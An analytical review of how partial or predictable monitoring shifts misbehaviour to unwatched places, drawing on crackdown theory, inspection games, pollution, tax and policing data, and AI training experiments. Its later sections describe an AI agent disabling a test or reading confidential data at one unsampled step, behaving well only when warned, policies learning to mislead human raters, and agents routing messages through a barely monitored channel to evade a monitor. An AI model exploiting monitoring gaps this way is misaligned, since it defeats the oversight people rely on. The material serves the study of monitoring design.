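Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, ask how a police force with limited resources should divide its attention among people who all look alike to it. In their opening example there are 100 citizens. Half would never commit a crime, and the other half would unless they were certain of being caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose at random, everyone faces only a 50% chance of a check, so 50 people commit a crime. Now suppose half the citizens have brown eyes, eye color is unrelated to crime, and the police announce that they will check every brown-eyed person and nobody else. No brown-eyed person commits a crime and 25 blue-eyed people do, so the same number of checks halves crime.

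Whether a crackdown reduces crime depends on how crime responds to coverage. On a plot of the crime rate against coverage, splitting the population into two groups with different coverage gives an average crime rate that lies on the straight line between two points of the curve. A crackdown helps if that line runs below the curve, as it does when a little coverage deters almost nobody and a lot deters many. If each additional check deters fewer people than the one before, covering everyone equally is best. Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police essentially never need more than two levels of coverage.

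They also criticize Lazear's scheme for leaving part of the material entirely unchecked. It is usually better to keep some chance of a check there, for example by telling students that certain topics are less likely to come up.

The assumptions that matter for relocation are that people know which group they are in before they act and that they cannot switch groups. If blue contact lenses were cheap, the brown-eyed people who wanted to commit a crime would buy them, and the crackdown would achieve nothing.

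Eeckhout and colleagues tested the theory on speeding in the Belgian province of East Flanders, where the police announced some radar checks in advance and carried out others without warning. An announcement named a stretch of highway and a six-hour period but not the position of the radar, which the police hid so that drivers could not slow down for it and then speed up again. The data cover 6.5 million cars between 2000 and 2003. A driver had a 20% to 24% chance of passing through a check on an announced stretch, compared with 1% to 2% otherwise.

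The announcements reduced speeding by between 2% and 19%, depending on the highway and the statistical model. On one highway, about 3.1% of drivers were speeding without an announcement, and announcements lowered that share by between 0.15 and 0.48 percentage points. So the great majority of speeders kept speeding even though a check had become more than ten times as likely. On the smallest of the three highways, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero once the model accounted for traffic, time and season.

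There is also some evidence on whether drivers could switch groups. The alternative routes were country roads with lower limits and traffic lights, and obeying the limit delayed a driver by only about three minutes. Eeckhout and colleagues therefore expect that few people changed their route or waited for the period to end. They also found that announcements did not reduce speeding on other roads, which is evidence against a favorable spillover. However, the radar recorded cars only where the police had placed it, so the data cannot show how much people sped in total or whether they made up for lost time after the announced stretch.

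Unlike these drivers, an AI agent can usually escape a crackdown, because it can move an offense to an earlier step with almost no effort. A crackdown on whole runs would be harder to escape, because the agent can't move its task into a different run. The payroll company could tell the agent at the start of some runs that every step will be read, and at the start of others that few or none will be. But if the company trained the agent this way, the agent would get the most reward by behaving well only when warned.

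### If the inspector cannot commit

The police in these models decide on a plan and keep to it, whereas the inspector in an *inspection game*, like the suspect, does whatever serves them best at the moment. *Optimal contracts for agents who play inspection games* (Forschungsportal Sachsen-Anhalt) describes the simplest version, with one inspector and one suspect. The inspector decides whether to inspect and the suspect decides whether to offend, each without seeing the other's choice.

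The only equilibrium is in *mixed strategies*, in which the inspector and the suspect each choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options. No fixed pair of choices is stable, because a suspect who is always inspected complies, which makes inspecting a waste of effort, and one who is never inspected offends, which makes an inspection worthwhile.

Suppose an inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by c, and an uncaught offense lowers it by a larger amount h. An inspection prevents the loss of h. The suspect gains g from an offense but loses F if there is an inspection, where F is larger than g.

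- The suspect is indifferent when the gain equals the expected penalty, g = pF, so the inspector inspects with probability p = g/F.
- The inspector is indifferent when the cost of inspecting equals the expected loss from not inspecting. If r is the probability of an offense, this means c = rh, so r = c/h.

With g = 1, F = 20, c = 1 and h = 10, the inspector inspects 5% of the time and the suspect offends 10% of the time. Doubling the penalty F to 40 halves the inspections to 2.5% but leaves the offenses at 10%, because the inspector responds to the harsher penalty by inspecting less. Offenses become rarer only if the inspection cost c falls or the inspector's loss h from an uncaught offense rises. The Sachsen-Anhalt project, which studies how to pay inspectors, points out that the usual model does not specify where the inspector's reward comes from.

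An inspector who can make a binding promise does much better. If the inspector announces a 5.1% chance of inspection and keeps to it even when nobody offends, the expected penalty is slightly above the gain from offending, so the suspect always complies. Offenses fall from 10% to zero with almost the same number of inspections. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) calls this leadership and argues that it suits inspection problems well because an inspector can announce a plan openly, which a suspect planning to break the law can hardly do.

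*Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) extends the result to multiple periods with a limited number of inspections. If the inspector commits to the same random schedule as in the game without commitment, the suspect acts legally as long as inspections remain, instead of offending some of the time. Once the suspect knows the last inspection is over, nothing deters an offense. The paper's 2014 version mentions using a roulette wheel to choose when to inspect, since the suspect has to be able to verify the odds.

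Such a commitment is easy to make with software, because a program set to sample 5% of transcripts will keep sampling 5% even after a month of finding nothing. A human team that reads fewer transcripts when it finds nothing is closer to the game without commitment. In either case, announcing the probability of a check is safe as long as the choice of transcripts stays secret.

### Violations that cannot stay small

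A random sample is unlikely to catch a bookkeeper who needs only one false invoice. It is much more likely to catch violations that must involve a large share of the items. The next table shows the chance that 30 random draws include no bad items, depending on the share of items that are bad.

| Share of bad items | Chance that 30 draws miss them all |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 99.97% |
| 1% | 74% |
| 10% | 4% |
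| 25% | 0.02% |
| 50% | less than one in a billion |

Blockchain engineers have designed a system that forces a violation from the top row of this table to the bottom one. A *blockchain* is a shared ledger kept by many computers, which adds transactions in batches called blocks. Small devices cannot download every block, so they receive a short summary and rely on better-equipped computers to warn them of fraud. A dishonest block producer can prevent that warning by publishing the summary but withholding the data that contains a fraudulent transaction, because nobody can prove the fraud without that data. *Primer on data availability checks* (Feist, 2019) notes that withholding 100 bytes of a 10-megabyte block is enough to hide such a transaction. Those bytes are 0.001% of the block, so a device that requested a few random pieces would almost certainly miss the gap.

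Al-Bassam, Sonnino and Buterin (2018), in *Fraud and Data Availability Proofs*, proposed solving this with an *erasure code*, which adds redundant pieces to data so that anyone can rebuild the whole from a part. In the simplest case, the data is two numbers, say 3 and 5. If they are plotted at positions 0 and 1, the straight line through them has the values 7 and 9 at positions 2 and 3. The producer must publish all four numbers. Two points determine a line, so anyone with two of the numbers can recover the other two, and a producer who wants to hide the 5 has to withhold at least three of the four.

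For N pieces the method is the same, with a polynomial of degree below N instead of a line. The producer publishes 2N values, and any N of them determine the rest. This is a *rate-one-half* code, since the data would fit in half of the published values. To hide any of the data, the producer must withhold more than half of the values, so each random request has a better than even chance of hitting a missing one. *Why sharding is great* (2021) explains that the code turns a check that everything is available into a check that half is available, and that 30 requests are enough for this. If the data cannot be recovered, the chance that all 30 succeed is below 1/2³⁰, or about one in 1.07 billion.

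One condition of the guarantee is that the producer has computed the redundant pieces correctly, since nobody can rebuild the data from incorrect ones. With the basic code, proving such an error takes as much data as the whole original block. Al-Bassam and colleagues therefore arrange the data in a square and encode its rows and columns separately, so that a single row or column can prove the error. But this arrangement also lets a producer hide data by withholding slightly more than a quarter of the pieces, so it takes 73 draws instead of 30 to bring the chance of a miss below one in a billion.

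The sampling also needs many participants. A dishonest producer can answer the first few devices in full and stop before it has released enough data for anyone to rebuild the block, so those devices wrongly accept it. Al-Bassam and colleagues propose using enough devices, and sending their requests anonymously and in random order so that the producer can't favor some of them. *Data availability sampling in practice* adds that a device that always asks for the same positions is easier to trick, just like a monitor with a fixed window. Ethereum, one of the biggest blockchains, adopted the method in an upgrade that the Ethereum Foundation's *Fusaka Mainnet Announcement* (2025) describes.

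Computer scientists have a more general version of the idea, the *probabilistically checkable proof*. A 1992 theorem states that anyone with an ordinary step-by-step proof can rewrite it, at a moderate increase in length, so that a checker needs to read only a fixed number of randomly chosen bits. The checker always accepts a correct proof, and rejects any supposed proof of a false statement at least half the time. Repeating the check makes a mistake as unlikely as one wants. In an ordinary proof, one wrong line among thousands can support a false conclusion, but the rewritten form spreads any such error over so much of the text that a few random bits will probably reveal it.

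An agent's ordinary behavior has no such structure. The payroll agent can disable a test with one command at step 12, and the other 39 steps may look exactly as they would in an honest run. Applying an erasure code to the finished transcript would guarantee that the whole transcript is available, but somebody would still have to find the bad step in it. The blockchain method works because a device can tell immediately whether a piece is missing, and because the code makes it impossible to hide one piece without withholding many. No known code does the same for behavior by turning one dishonest action into many recognizably dishonest ones.

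Some violations require many steps, such as copying a huge database through a slow connection, so a small random sample of steps will probably include one of them. Others are small but leave a lasting trace. A test disabled at step 12 is usually still disabled at the end of the run, so the payroll company can catch it by comparing the test files before and after, without reading any of the 40 steps. This comparison catches only violations that alter those files. If the agent reads a confidential salary list at step 12 and changes nothing, the only trace may be in the record of that step, and a checker that randomly samples ten of the 40 steps will miss it three times out of four.

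## Field data: pollution, tax, schools and policing

Inspectors' records usually cover only what the inspectors check. To see what people do elsewhere, researchers have needed an independent source of data, such as a satellite, pupils' test scores or a line of the tax return that nobody previously verified.

### Air monitors that run one day in six

Under the US Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets limits on particulate matter, the tiny particles in outdoor air. A county that exceeds a limit faces stricter permits for its factories and may lose federal highway money. Many monitoring sites collect the particles on a filter that a technician has to fetch. The EPA estimated in 1993 that running such a site cost about $41,000 a year with daily sampling and $21,000 with sampling every sixth day. It therefore let many sites sample one day in six, and at the end of each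 year it published the sampling dates for the next year.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a NASA satellite to observe pollution on the five days of each six-day cycle when the monitors were off. The satellite passes over at about 10:30 each morning and measures how much sunlight the particles block, in squares of 10 by 10 kilometers. From 2001 to 2013, pollution near 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties was on average 1.6% higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones, a gap about as large as the one between weekdays and weekends. Pollution was similar across the five unmonitored days and dipped sharply on the monitored day.

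Few other things follow a six-day cycle, and monitoring dates move through the days of the week, so traffic and working hours cannot produce the dip. Zou also checked places where nobody had a reason to react to the schedule, and found no dip around sites that sample every day or around more than 800 sites that mostly follow the same six-day calendar but measure pollutants without a legal limit. At 490 sites that closed during the period, the dip was about 2.1% while the monitor was running and disappeared after it closed.

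The closures also help show whether polluters had been shifting emissions from monitored to unmonitored days. If they had, closing a monitor should have made the former off-days cleaner. Zou compared the closed sites with others in the same state that stayed open, and found that pollution rose on former monitoring days and hardly changed on the rest. This indicates that monitoring had reduced pollution only on the days it covered, without relocating it to other days.

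That test could easily have missed a small shift, though. If polluters had spread the missing emissions evenly over the other five days, a gap of 2.1% would have raised each of those days by only about 0.35%. Zou estimated a rise of 0.87% across all days after a closure, and even that was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Still, the data fit a temporary cutback better than a routine shift.

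The gap exceeded 7% when a county's average for the previous month had been above the annual limit, and there was no gap when the air had recently been clean. Factories don't usually see last month's monitor readings, but local air agencies do, so Zou looked at the agencies. Many of them issue public warnings on days with bad air and ask residents to drive less and save energy. Among 6,232 such warnings between 2004 and 2013, a warning was about 10% more likely to begin on a monitoring day than on another day, which amounts to roughly 100 warnings timed to the schedule.

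Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood product manufacturers, which run at about 60% of capacity and can choose when to produce. Concentrations of power plants did not predict large gaps, although power plants emit more particles in total. Coal plants often run around the clock, and slowing them down for a day would be expensive.

The satellite comparison can show that the schedule caused the gap, since the gap follows the calendar and ends when the monitoring does, but it cannot identify who responded. Each measurement covers the whole column of air above 100 square kilometers at one moment of the day, and wind carries particles across county lines. Some counties even had cleaner air on unmonitored days, which Zou attributes to pollution blowing in from their neighbors. The evidence on warnings and industries makes some explanations more likely than others, but no measurement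 in the study shows a particular factory or agency changing its behavior.

### The Inspector General's newer figures

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (September 2025) used more recent data, from 2016 to 2020, to compare estimated pollution at each of 877 sites on days when the site was running and days when it was not. The air was significantly worse on offline days at 151 of 423 intermittent sites (about 36%) and at 22 of 609 daily sites (about 4%). Sites that changed their schedule count in both groups. Only 17 intermittent sites had significantly worse air on days when they were running.

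These figures are larger than Zou's but are weaker evidence of strategy. The office did not adjust for weather or season, or exclude wildfires. One smoky week can raise a site's average for offline days without anyone reacting to the calendar, and because intermittent sites follow a common national schedule, the same event can affect many sites at once. The pollution estimates also combined satellite data with readings from ground monitors, so they may not be fully independent of whether a monitor was running. Part of the difference between 36% and 4% may arise because daily sites are rarely offline, and a test on only a few days is less likely to detect a gap.

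The two analyses also disagree about where the problem is worst. Zou found a gap of less than 0.3%, not statistically significant, at sites that sample every third day. In a separate national analysis for 2014 to 2020, the EPA Office of Inspector General found that pollution at these sites was about 9% higher on offline days, while its result for sites that sample every sixth day was inconclusive. If people were exploiting the schedule, one would expect a larger gap where monitors run less often. The office lists the simple model and the outliers among the reasons to doubt the size of its estimates, and it does not accuse any site of wrongdoing. The EPA replied that its analyses did not support the findings, but it did not share those analyses with the office.

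Daily sites have no scheduled days off, so when one is offline, somebody has usually switched it off or it has failed. The office found pollution about 4% higher on such days. A local agency that expects bad air could schedule maintenance for that day, which would change when the monitor runs rather than when the pollution occurs. An earlier screening by an EPA office found that 79 of 1,343 particle monitors had a higher share of missing data on high-pollution days, though the monitoring network as a whole did not. Equipment may also fail more often in smoke or heat, and neither analysis can separate those failures from maintenance timed to avoid recording bad air.

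The EPA stopped publishing future schedules in December 2024 and now gives them only to agencies and others who need them. That should make planning harder for factories. It will have less effect on local governments, which still receive the dates and which Zou's evidence on warnings suggests are the ones acting on them.

### Teachers after the last visit

In 2009, Washington, DC's public schools began sending observers into each teacher's classroom five times a year, mostly without warning. The scores counted toward a rating that could bring a bonus of up to $25,000, a pay freeze or dismissal. Each visit had to fall within a set period. The principal's second visit came between December 1 and March 15, and an outside evaluator's second visit could come any time from February. A teacher who had already received both of these visits knew that nobody else would come until the next period opened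 in mid-March.

In *Does Monitoring Change Teacher Pedagogy and Student Outcomes?*, Phipps (2024) used these gaps to compare teachers who could still expect a visit with teachers who could not. The data cover three years of fourth and fifth grade, with about 4,000 students and 220 teachers a year. A quarter of the teachers had unmonitored time before the spring tests, about six school days on average. Each unmonitored day lowered their students' reading and math scores by about 0.01 standard deviations, or about 0.05 in total for the average teacher in this group.

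The comparison would be biased if principals visited weak teachers first. Phipps found no sign of this in teachers' experience, their past ratings or their students' earlier scores. The main analysis also compares each teacher with the same teacher in other years. Unmonitored days after the tests had no effect on scores, as expected if the earlier result came from what happened in the classroom.

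Students' behavior in class also seems to have worsened. Each unmonitored day added 0.006 suspensions per student over the year, compared with an average of 0.127. Because the yearly total rose, teachers had not simply delayed suspensions until the observers were gone. Phipps thinks lessons became less well prepared and less engaging, which gave students more reason to act up. The evidence for this is indirect because nobody scored the unobserved lessons, but teachers who were more likely to be visited on a given day scored better on questioning and pacing when the visit came.

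Every teacher in the study was observed at some point in the year, so there is no comparison group of teachers who were never observed. The lower scores may mean that teachers worked less hard than normal after their last visit, or that those still waiting for one worked harder than normal. Phipps considers it unlikely that the unmonitored teachers neglected their work altogether, because they were under pressure to raise test scores. The result is also specific to the weeks before an exam, when a few days of intensive teaching can change a score without much effect on what students know a year later.

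### When the tax office checks one line

Tax returns provide a cleaner test of relocation than air pollution data, because the checked and unchecked parts are lines on the same form. A company pays tax on its profit, which is revenue minus costs. Ecuador's tax authority began comparing the revenue companies reported with the payments that customers, credit card companies and banks reported making to them. It had no similarly complete record of the companies' costs.

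In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied almost 8,000 notices that the tax authority emailed in 2011 and 2012 to companies whose reported revenue was too low. The notices concerned tax years that were already over, so a company could change what it reported but not what it had sold. Most companies ignored the notice. Between 11% and 19% filed a corrected return, depending on the round. Companies that hadn't received a notice almost never corrected their returns, so a notified company's original return is a good comparison for its corrected one.

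In the rounds where the notice stated the revenue the authority had calculated, companies that raised their reported revenue added 93 cents for every dollar of the discrepancy. More than a third of the corrected returns matched the authority's figure exactly. Across all rounds, companies that raised their reported revenue also raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. A company with a $100,000 discrepancy would thus have added about $93,000 in revenue and $89,000 in costs, leaving less than $4,000 of additional taxable profit. The notices brought in about $2 million in tax. They would have brought in about $23 million if the companies that corrected their returns had accepted the revenue figure and changed nothing else.

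Some of these costs may have been real. Carrillo and colleagues point out that a company trying to look small has a reason to leave out both sales and expenses, and about a quarter of all Ecuadorian returns listed lower costs than the company's own suppliers had reported. A company that had forgotten a whole branch of its business would also add both revenue and costs when correcting its return. But 28% of the notified companies had originally reported no revenue at all, which is hard to explain as an oversight. The profit margin on the added business was also unrelated to the margin the company had reported before, and the line that companies raised most often was "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to verify. Carrillo and colleagues conclude that at least some of the costs were probably fake, but they could not say how many without fully auditing each company.

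This is the strongest case of relocation in the field data. The check covered one line, the same company could offset it on another at almost no expense, and the two changes nearly cancel out. However, the relocation was in reports, not in business activity. Carrillo and colleagues also cite a 2008 study by Dean Yang of customs in the Philippines, where enforcement against one method of avoiding duty led to a shift to another.

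Danish data show a similar divide between income the tax agency can verify and income it cannot, but they do not show evasion moving from one to the other. For *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2010), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues worked with the agency on a sample of about 42,800 people. The agency chose half of them at random for a thorough audit, without telling them in advance. Taxpayers understated their income by only 0.3% where an employer or bank had also reported it, and by about 37% where only they had reported it. The true figure for self-reported income is probably higher, since auditors can't trace everything. Third parties report 95% of income in Denmark, so total evasion came to about 1.8%.

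The gap between 0.3% and 37% could have arisen because employer reporting pushed evasion into other kinds of income, or because it stopped people from hiding wages and had no other effect. To tell which, a researcher would need to know how much self-employment income the same people hid before employers began reporting, and the Danish experiment did not vary employer reporting. People whose only income is a salary may have nowhere to move their evasion, whereas an Ecuadorian company always reports costs, which it can overstate.

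### Audits of one year and reports in the next

An audit of one tax year is also a partial check, because it leaves later years unexamined. Some laboratory experiments have found that people cheat more just after an audit, apparently because they believe another is unlikely to follow soon. Researchers call this the bomb-crater effect, after First World War soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they thought a second shell would not land in the same place.

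*The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2019) compares people in Britain whom the tax authority picked at random for audits between 1999 and 2009, more than 53,000 returns in all, with people it could have picked but didn't. Those audited reported more tax for at least five years afterward. Over those years, the additional tax came to 1.5 times what the audits had recovered. The authority did not tell people that it had chosen them at random, so they could not know whether their returns had looked suspicious.

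Only people whose returns contained errors changed what they reported after an audit, whereas a general increase in honesty or fear would have affected everyone audited. The effect also lasted longer for kinds of income that vary little from year to year, and faded quickly for volatile ones. Advani and colleagues infer that audits work by giving the tax authority information. Once the authority knows someone's true pension or rent for one year, a much lower figure in the next looks odd. Auditing one year therefore makes later returns easier to judge, even if they aren't audited.

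The British data complicate the Danish findings because third-party reports predicted how much people misreported an income source, but not whether they misreported it. According to IFS, a British economic research institute, 29% of those who declared only employment income had made errors, even though employers also report that income. Third-party reports appear to keep errors small without always preventing them.

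Denmark's experiment had a similar result over a shorter period. In the year after the audits, the audited half reported more income than the unaudited half, and nearly all of the difference was in self-reported income. The agency also sent some employees a letter saying they would be audited, sent others a letter saying half of their group would be, and sent the rest nothing. Both letters led people to correct their reported income upward, and the letter that promised a certain audit had the larger effect.

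Those audits were thorough, but most audits of individuals in the United States are now letters that ask for documents about particular items. They cost $564 on average, compared with $6,418 for an audit in person. If checking a few lines of a tax return pushes evasion to the others, audits by mail should improve later compliance less than audits in person. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) examined about 380,000 self-employed Americans, of whom more than 3,000 were audited in person for 2014 and almost 14,000 by mail. The table shows how the audited people's reported tax changed afterward, relative to similar people who were not audited.

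| Type of audit | Began before the next return was filed | Began after the next return was filed |
|---|---|---|
| In person | up 42% over two years | up 21% |
| By mail | down 3% in the first year, 6% in the second | up 26% |

Both kinds of mail audit are narrow, but only the early ones reduced reported tax, so narrow scope cannot be the whole explanation. Beer and colleagues found that differences in the items audited, such as refundable credits, did not account for this. They suspect a psychological cause but have not identified it. One survey they cite found that most people who had been through a mail audit said they had never been audited, so many may learn little from a mail audit about their future risk.

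The tax agency also chose whom to audit, and how, based on its suspicions. Beer and colleagues tried to correct for this by matching audited and unaudited people on more than 200 variables, including the agency's risk scores, but matching, unlike random selection, cannot rule out every difference between the groups. They also measured total reported tax rather than individual lines. The fall of 3% to 6% may therefore have nothing to do with evasion moving from audited to unaudited items.

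### Police patrols and the next street

Criminologists have tested for relocation more often than anyone else, because it is an obvious objection to concentrating police on hot spots, a few street corners with a lot of crime. Offenders might move around the corner, which criminologists call *displacement*. The opposite result is a *diffusion of benefits*, in which crime also falls on nearby streets without extra patrols. Evaluators usually look for both in a zone of a block or two around each hot spot, and compare it with the zone around a similar place that received no additional police.

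In 2011, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues reviewed 44 evaluations of geographically focused policing and pooled the results of 16. Crime fell significantly in the targeted areas. The average change in the surrounding areas was also a decrease, but it was not statistically significant. A larger review by Braga, Turchan and colleagues in 2019 covered 65 studies with 78 tests of hot-spot policing, 62 of which reported a notable reduction in crime or disorder. The pooled reduction was small but statistically significant, and where evaluators had measured nearby areas, the benefits tended to spread to them.

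On average, the police do not appear to be moving crime from hot spots to nearby streets. But measuring crime within two blocks of a hot spot does not show whether offenders go across town, wait for the patrol to end or switch to a different kind of crime. Displacement over a larger area would also be harder to detect because each street would see less of it. Many of the studies were designed to measure crime at the hot spots and had too few places to estimate small changes around them.

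The largest experiment had less favorable results. Blattman, Green and colleagues reported in 2021 on 1,919 streets in Bogotá, Colombia, where the city randomly assigned some to eight months of doubled patrols, some to better municipal services, some to both and some to neither. Crime fell only modestly on the targeted streets, and property crime seemed to move to streets nearby. The researchers could rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2% to 3%. The results for the most serious violent crimes were more encouraging but uncertain. The experiment was large enough to detect small changes on many neighboring streets, unlike most of the dozens of other studies, but results from one city do not overturn theirs.

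### What separates relocation from wider compliance

A predictable gap in monitoring is enough to make people behave differently inside and outside it. Polluters and local officials knew the sampling dates a year ahead, and teachers knew when their last visit before the tests was over. In both cases, they behaved better while the check applied. Neither case shows relocation, which would require behavior in the gap to be worse than it would have been with no checks at all. Checking more often may also help, even without secrecy. Zou found hardly any response at sites that sampled every third day on an equally public calendar, although the Inspector General's figures for later years cast some doubt on that finding.

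Relocation also requires a substitute, and the shift is more complete when the substitute is easier to use. An Ecuadorian company could cancel a dollar of revenue by entering a dollar of costs on the same tax return. A wood-products factory with spare capacity can postpone a day's production, but doing so is expensive for a coal plant. The pattern in Bogotá also fits if a thief who finds one street patrolled can steal on the next, while much violence arises from a quarrel with a particular person and can't be redirected to someone elsewhere. However, these explanations came after the results, and none of the researchers directly varied how easy the substitute was to use.

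Uncertainty about coverage probably explains part of the spread of benefits in policing, because offenders can see more officers but not where the extra patrols end. Uncertainty can also reduce compliance. In Ecuador's first round of notices, the tax authority told companies that their reported revenue was too low without saying by how much. Companies that raised it did so by only 36 cents per dollar of the discrepancy, compared with 93 cents in later rounds, when the notices stated the figure. The rounds covered different tax years and the authority did not assign them at random, but the most likely reason for the difference is that companies underestimated how much the authority knew. Uncertainty extends compliance when people overestimate the reach of a check, but when they underestimate it, telling them the truth works better, as announcing checks sometimes does in Lazear's model.

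## Training experiments: a monitor that reads one channel or the opening of a text

Most of the field researchers could not control what was monitored, but someone who trains a model can choose what the monitor reads, repeat the training without a monitor, and measure the part that the monitor did not read.

The best-known early case comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train simulated robots. Evaluators compared pairs of short video clips. One robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp. The hand was at the wrong depth, which the evaluators had trouble judging. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could estimate depth.

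OpenAI tells this as an anecdote, and gives no count of false grasps and describes no second robot trained with the lines from the beginning. This would be relocation only if the robot gave up real grasps for false ones, and it may never have learned to grasp at all.

### Raters with three or ten minutes

Human evaluators can also miss part of a behavior because they run out of time. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this with programming problems and reading questions in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Human raters judged outputs only before and after training. During training, the researchers optimized the policy against automatic stand-ins for the raters.

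For the programming problems, a pilot study found that raters wrote 2.4 simple tests per program on average. The researchers therefore rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests of each problem, out of 34 on average. Ten students then had ten minutes per program to decide whether it was correct, without knowing whether it came from the policy before or after training. Training raised the share of programs they accepted by 14 percentage points but barely made the programs more correct. They accepted 30% of the wrong programs before training and 48% after.

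The students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become careless. But those programs were harder to read, so the students had to rely on their three to five tests, and wrong programs could now pass all of them. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test. In one example, the trained policy's program passed every test the student wrote but only 27% of the full set, compared with 58% for the earlier policy's program. The errors seem to have moved from simple inputs to complicated ones, although we cannot tell from one example how often that happened.

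Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness instead of the stand-ins. Those policies became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled the raters far less often. The gap between the stand-ins and true correctness therefore contributed to the misleading outputs, beyond any effect of training itself.

The results on the reading questions are harder to interpret. The policy had to choose between two answers about a story of around 5,000 tokens and argue for its choice. Raters had three minutes to judge the answer, with access to the story. Training raised the share of wrong answers they accepted from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that neither reward model received the story. The policy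 received only the story's opening, which lacked the information needed to answer in 86% to 88% of cases, according to a language model they used to check. The policy usually couldn't determine the right answer and the reward model couldn't check it, so training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded.

The researchers then gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer base model and had the policy reason before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they truncated the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the policy failed to learn the task but does not fully explain the reward hacking.

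The original researchers told Chandna, Fluri and Carroll that they had limited the information deliberately, because human evaluators often have too little. The replication covered only one of the two reading setups and used no human raters. Still, its findings show that the reading result concerns a reward model that lacked the material to judge an answer, much like the judge without retrieved passages in Kumar and colleagues' example. It is therefore weak evidence about ordinary human feedback. The programming result is less affected, though training there also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

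### Two routes, one of them barely watched

Liu and Xia's two-route game directly tests relocation, because two of its versions differ only in the monitor's coverage. Each round, the sender sees one of four targets and one of four keys, then picks one of eight symbols and a route. The receiver sees the key, the route and, if the message arrives, the symbol, and must name the target. The sender and receiver were not taught a code, but after 2,000 unmonitored updates they had developed a working one in all 20 runs of the first batch and in 19 of 20 in the repeat.

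Each run then continued for 4,000 updates in five versions:

- **No monitor.** Training goes on as before.
- **Fixed partial coverage.** The monitor inspects 90% of public messages and 5% of shadow messages and penalizes each one it inspects.
- **Online partial coverage.** The monitor learns to guess the target from the messages it inspects, without seeing the key, and imposes a penalty only when it guesses correctly with enough confidence. It inspects more as traffic grows, up to 95% on the public route but never more than 15% on the shadow route.
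- **Online complete coverage.** The same monitor can inspect up to 95% on both routes.
- **Penalty on correct answers.** The agents lose 1.1 points whenever the receiver is right, whichever route they used.

The table gives the results of the first batch and the repeat.

| Version | Messages on the shadow route | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 14% / 14% | 99% / 97% |
| Fixed partial coverage | 80% / 70% | 91% / 91% |
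| Online partial coverage | 84% / 71% | 91% / 91% |
| Online complete coverage | 27% / 26% | 98% / 99% |
| Penalty on correct answers | 0% / 0% | 19% / 14% |

Online partial coverage raised the shadow route's share by 70 percentage points in the first batch (95% interval 57 to 83) and 58 in the repeat (41 to 74). As expected under the relocation condition, the agents used this route even though it costs more and loses more messages, and they still answered 91% of rounds correctly. When the researchers shuffled messages among rounds with the same key and route, accuracy fell by 59 points in the first batch and 56 in the repeat, so the receiver still relied on the messages.

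The monitor worked well under partial coverage, guessing the target correctly about 90% of the time, but the agents got around it by giving it less to inspect. They could also have disguised their messages by changing what the symbols meant with each key, since both agents saw a key that the monitor did not. Liu and Xia had set a standard for such a code in advance, and none of the 40 runs met it. Unlike the shadow route, a scrambled code would have carried no sending penalty, but the sender and receiver would have had to change their meanings together, whereas the sender can switch routes alone.

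Complete coverage removed about four fifths of the move to the shadow route. The receiver can see which route a message took, so the choice of route can itself carry information, which probably explains the remaining move better than an attempt to escape the monitor does. Under complete coverage, about one message in four used the shadow route, and the route alone revealed almost as much about the target as it would if the sender reserved that route for one target out of four.

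The agents also kept communicating under complete coverage, since at a penalty of 0.8 sending a message still earned about as much as guessing. In a related game, Liu and Xia first taught the sender a code and then tried penalties from 0 to 8. With complete coverage, the agents kept communicating at penalties up to 2, but at 8 the receiver's success rate fell to chance. With partial coverage, a penalty of 8 moved nearly all messages to the shadow route, and the receiver still succeeded more than 99% of the time.

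The penalty on correct answers shows how a low count of the targeted behavior can mislead. A correct answer earned 1 point but incurred a 1.1-point penalty, so agents scored higher by answering incorrectly. They answered correctly less often than the 25% expected from guessing, which means they were giving wrong answers on purpose. The low rate of successful coordination would have made the penalty look effective.

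Liu and Xia replaced it with a cleaner test of suppression in 20 new runs. The sender could now stay silent, and every message carried a penalty of 1.1 points on either route, whether or not the answer was right. The share of rounds with a message fell from 73% without the penalty to 5% with it. Of the 20 policies, 18 became completely silent. The other two kept sending in about half of all rounds, although the penalty was larger than the reward for a right answer, so training had apparently failed to find the better option of staying silent. Only 16 of the 20 pairs had formed a working code before the penalty began, so at least 14 of the 18 silent policies had stopped using a working code.

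This game is too small to show how often a language model would relocate its behavior. The agents did not have to discover the shadow route and had no honest way to earn the same reward. Without messages, the receiver can only guess, whereas the payroll agent can repair the fault instead of disabling the test. Relocating the behavior rather than giving it up is therefore more attractive in the game than in many real tasks.

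Liu and Xia found the same shift with two older learning algorithms in another game. They also ran a more realistic version that used a month of real internet delay and availability measurements, though the messages and monitor errors were invented. Traffic again moved under partial coverage. It also shifted slightly under complete coverage, but by more than the limit they had set in advance, so they count that test as failed.

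### Cutting the reasoning short

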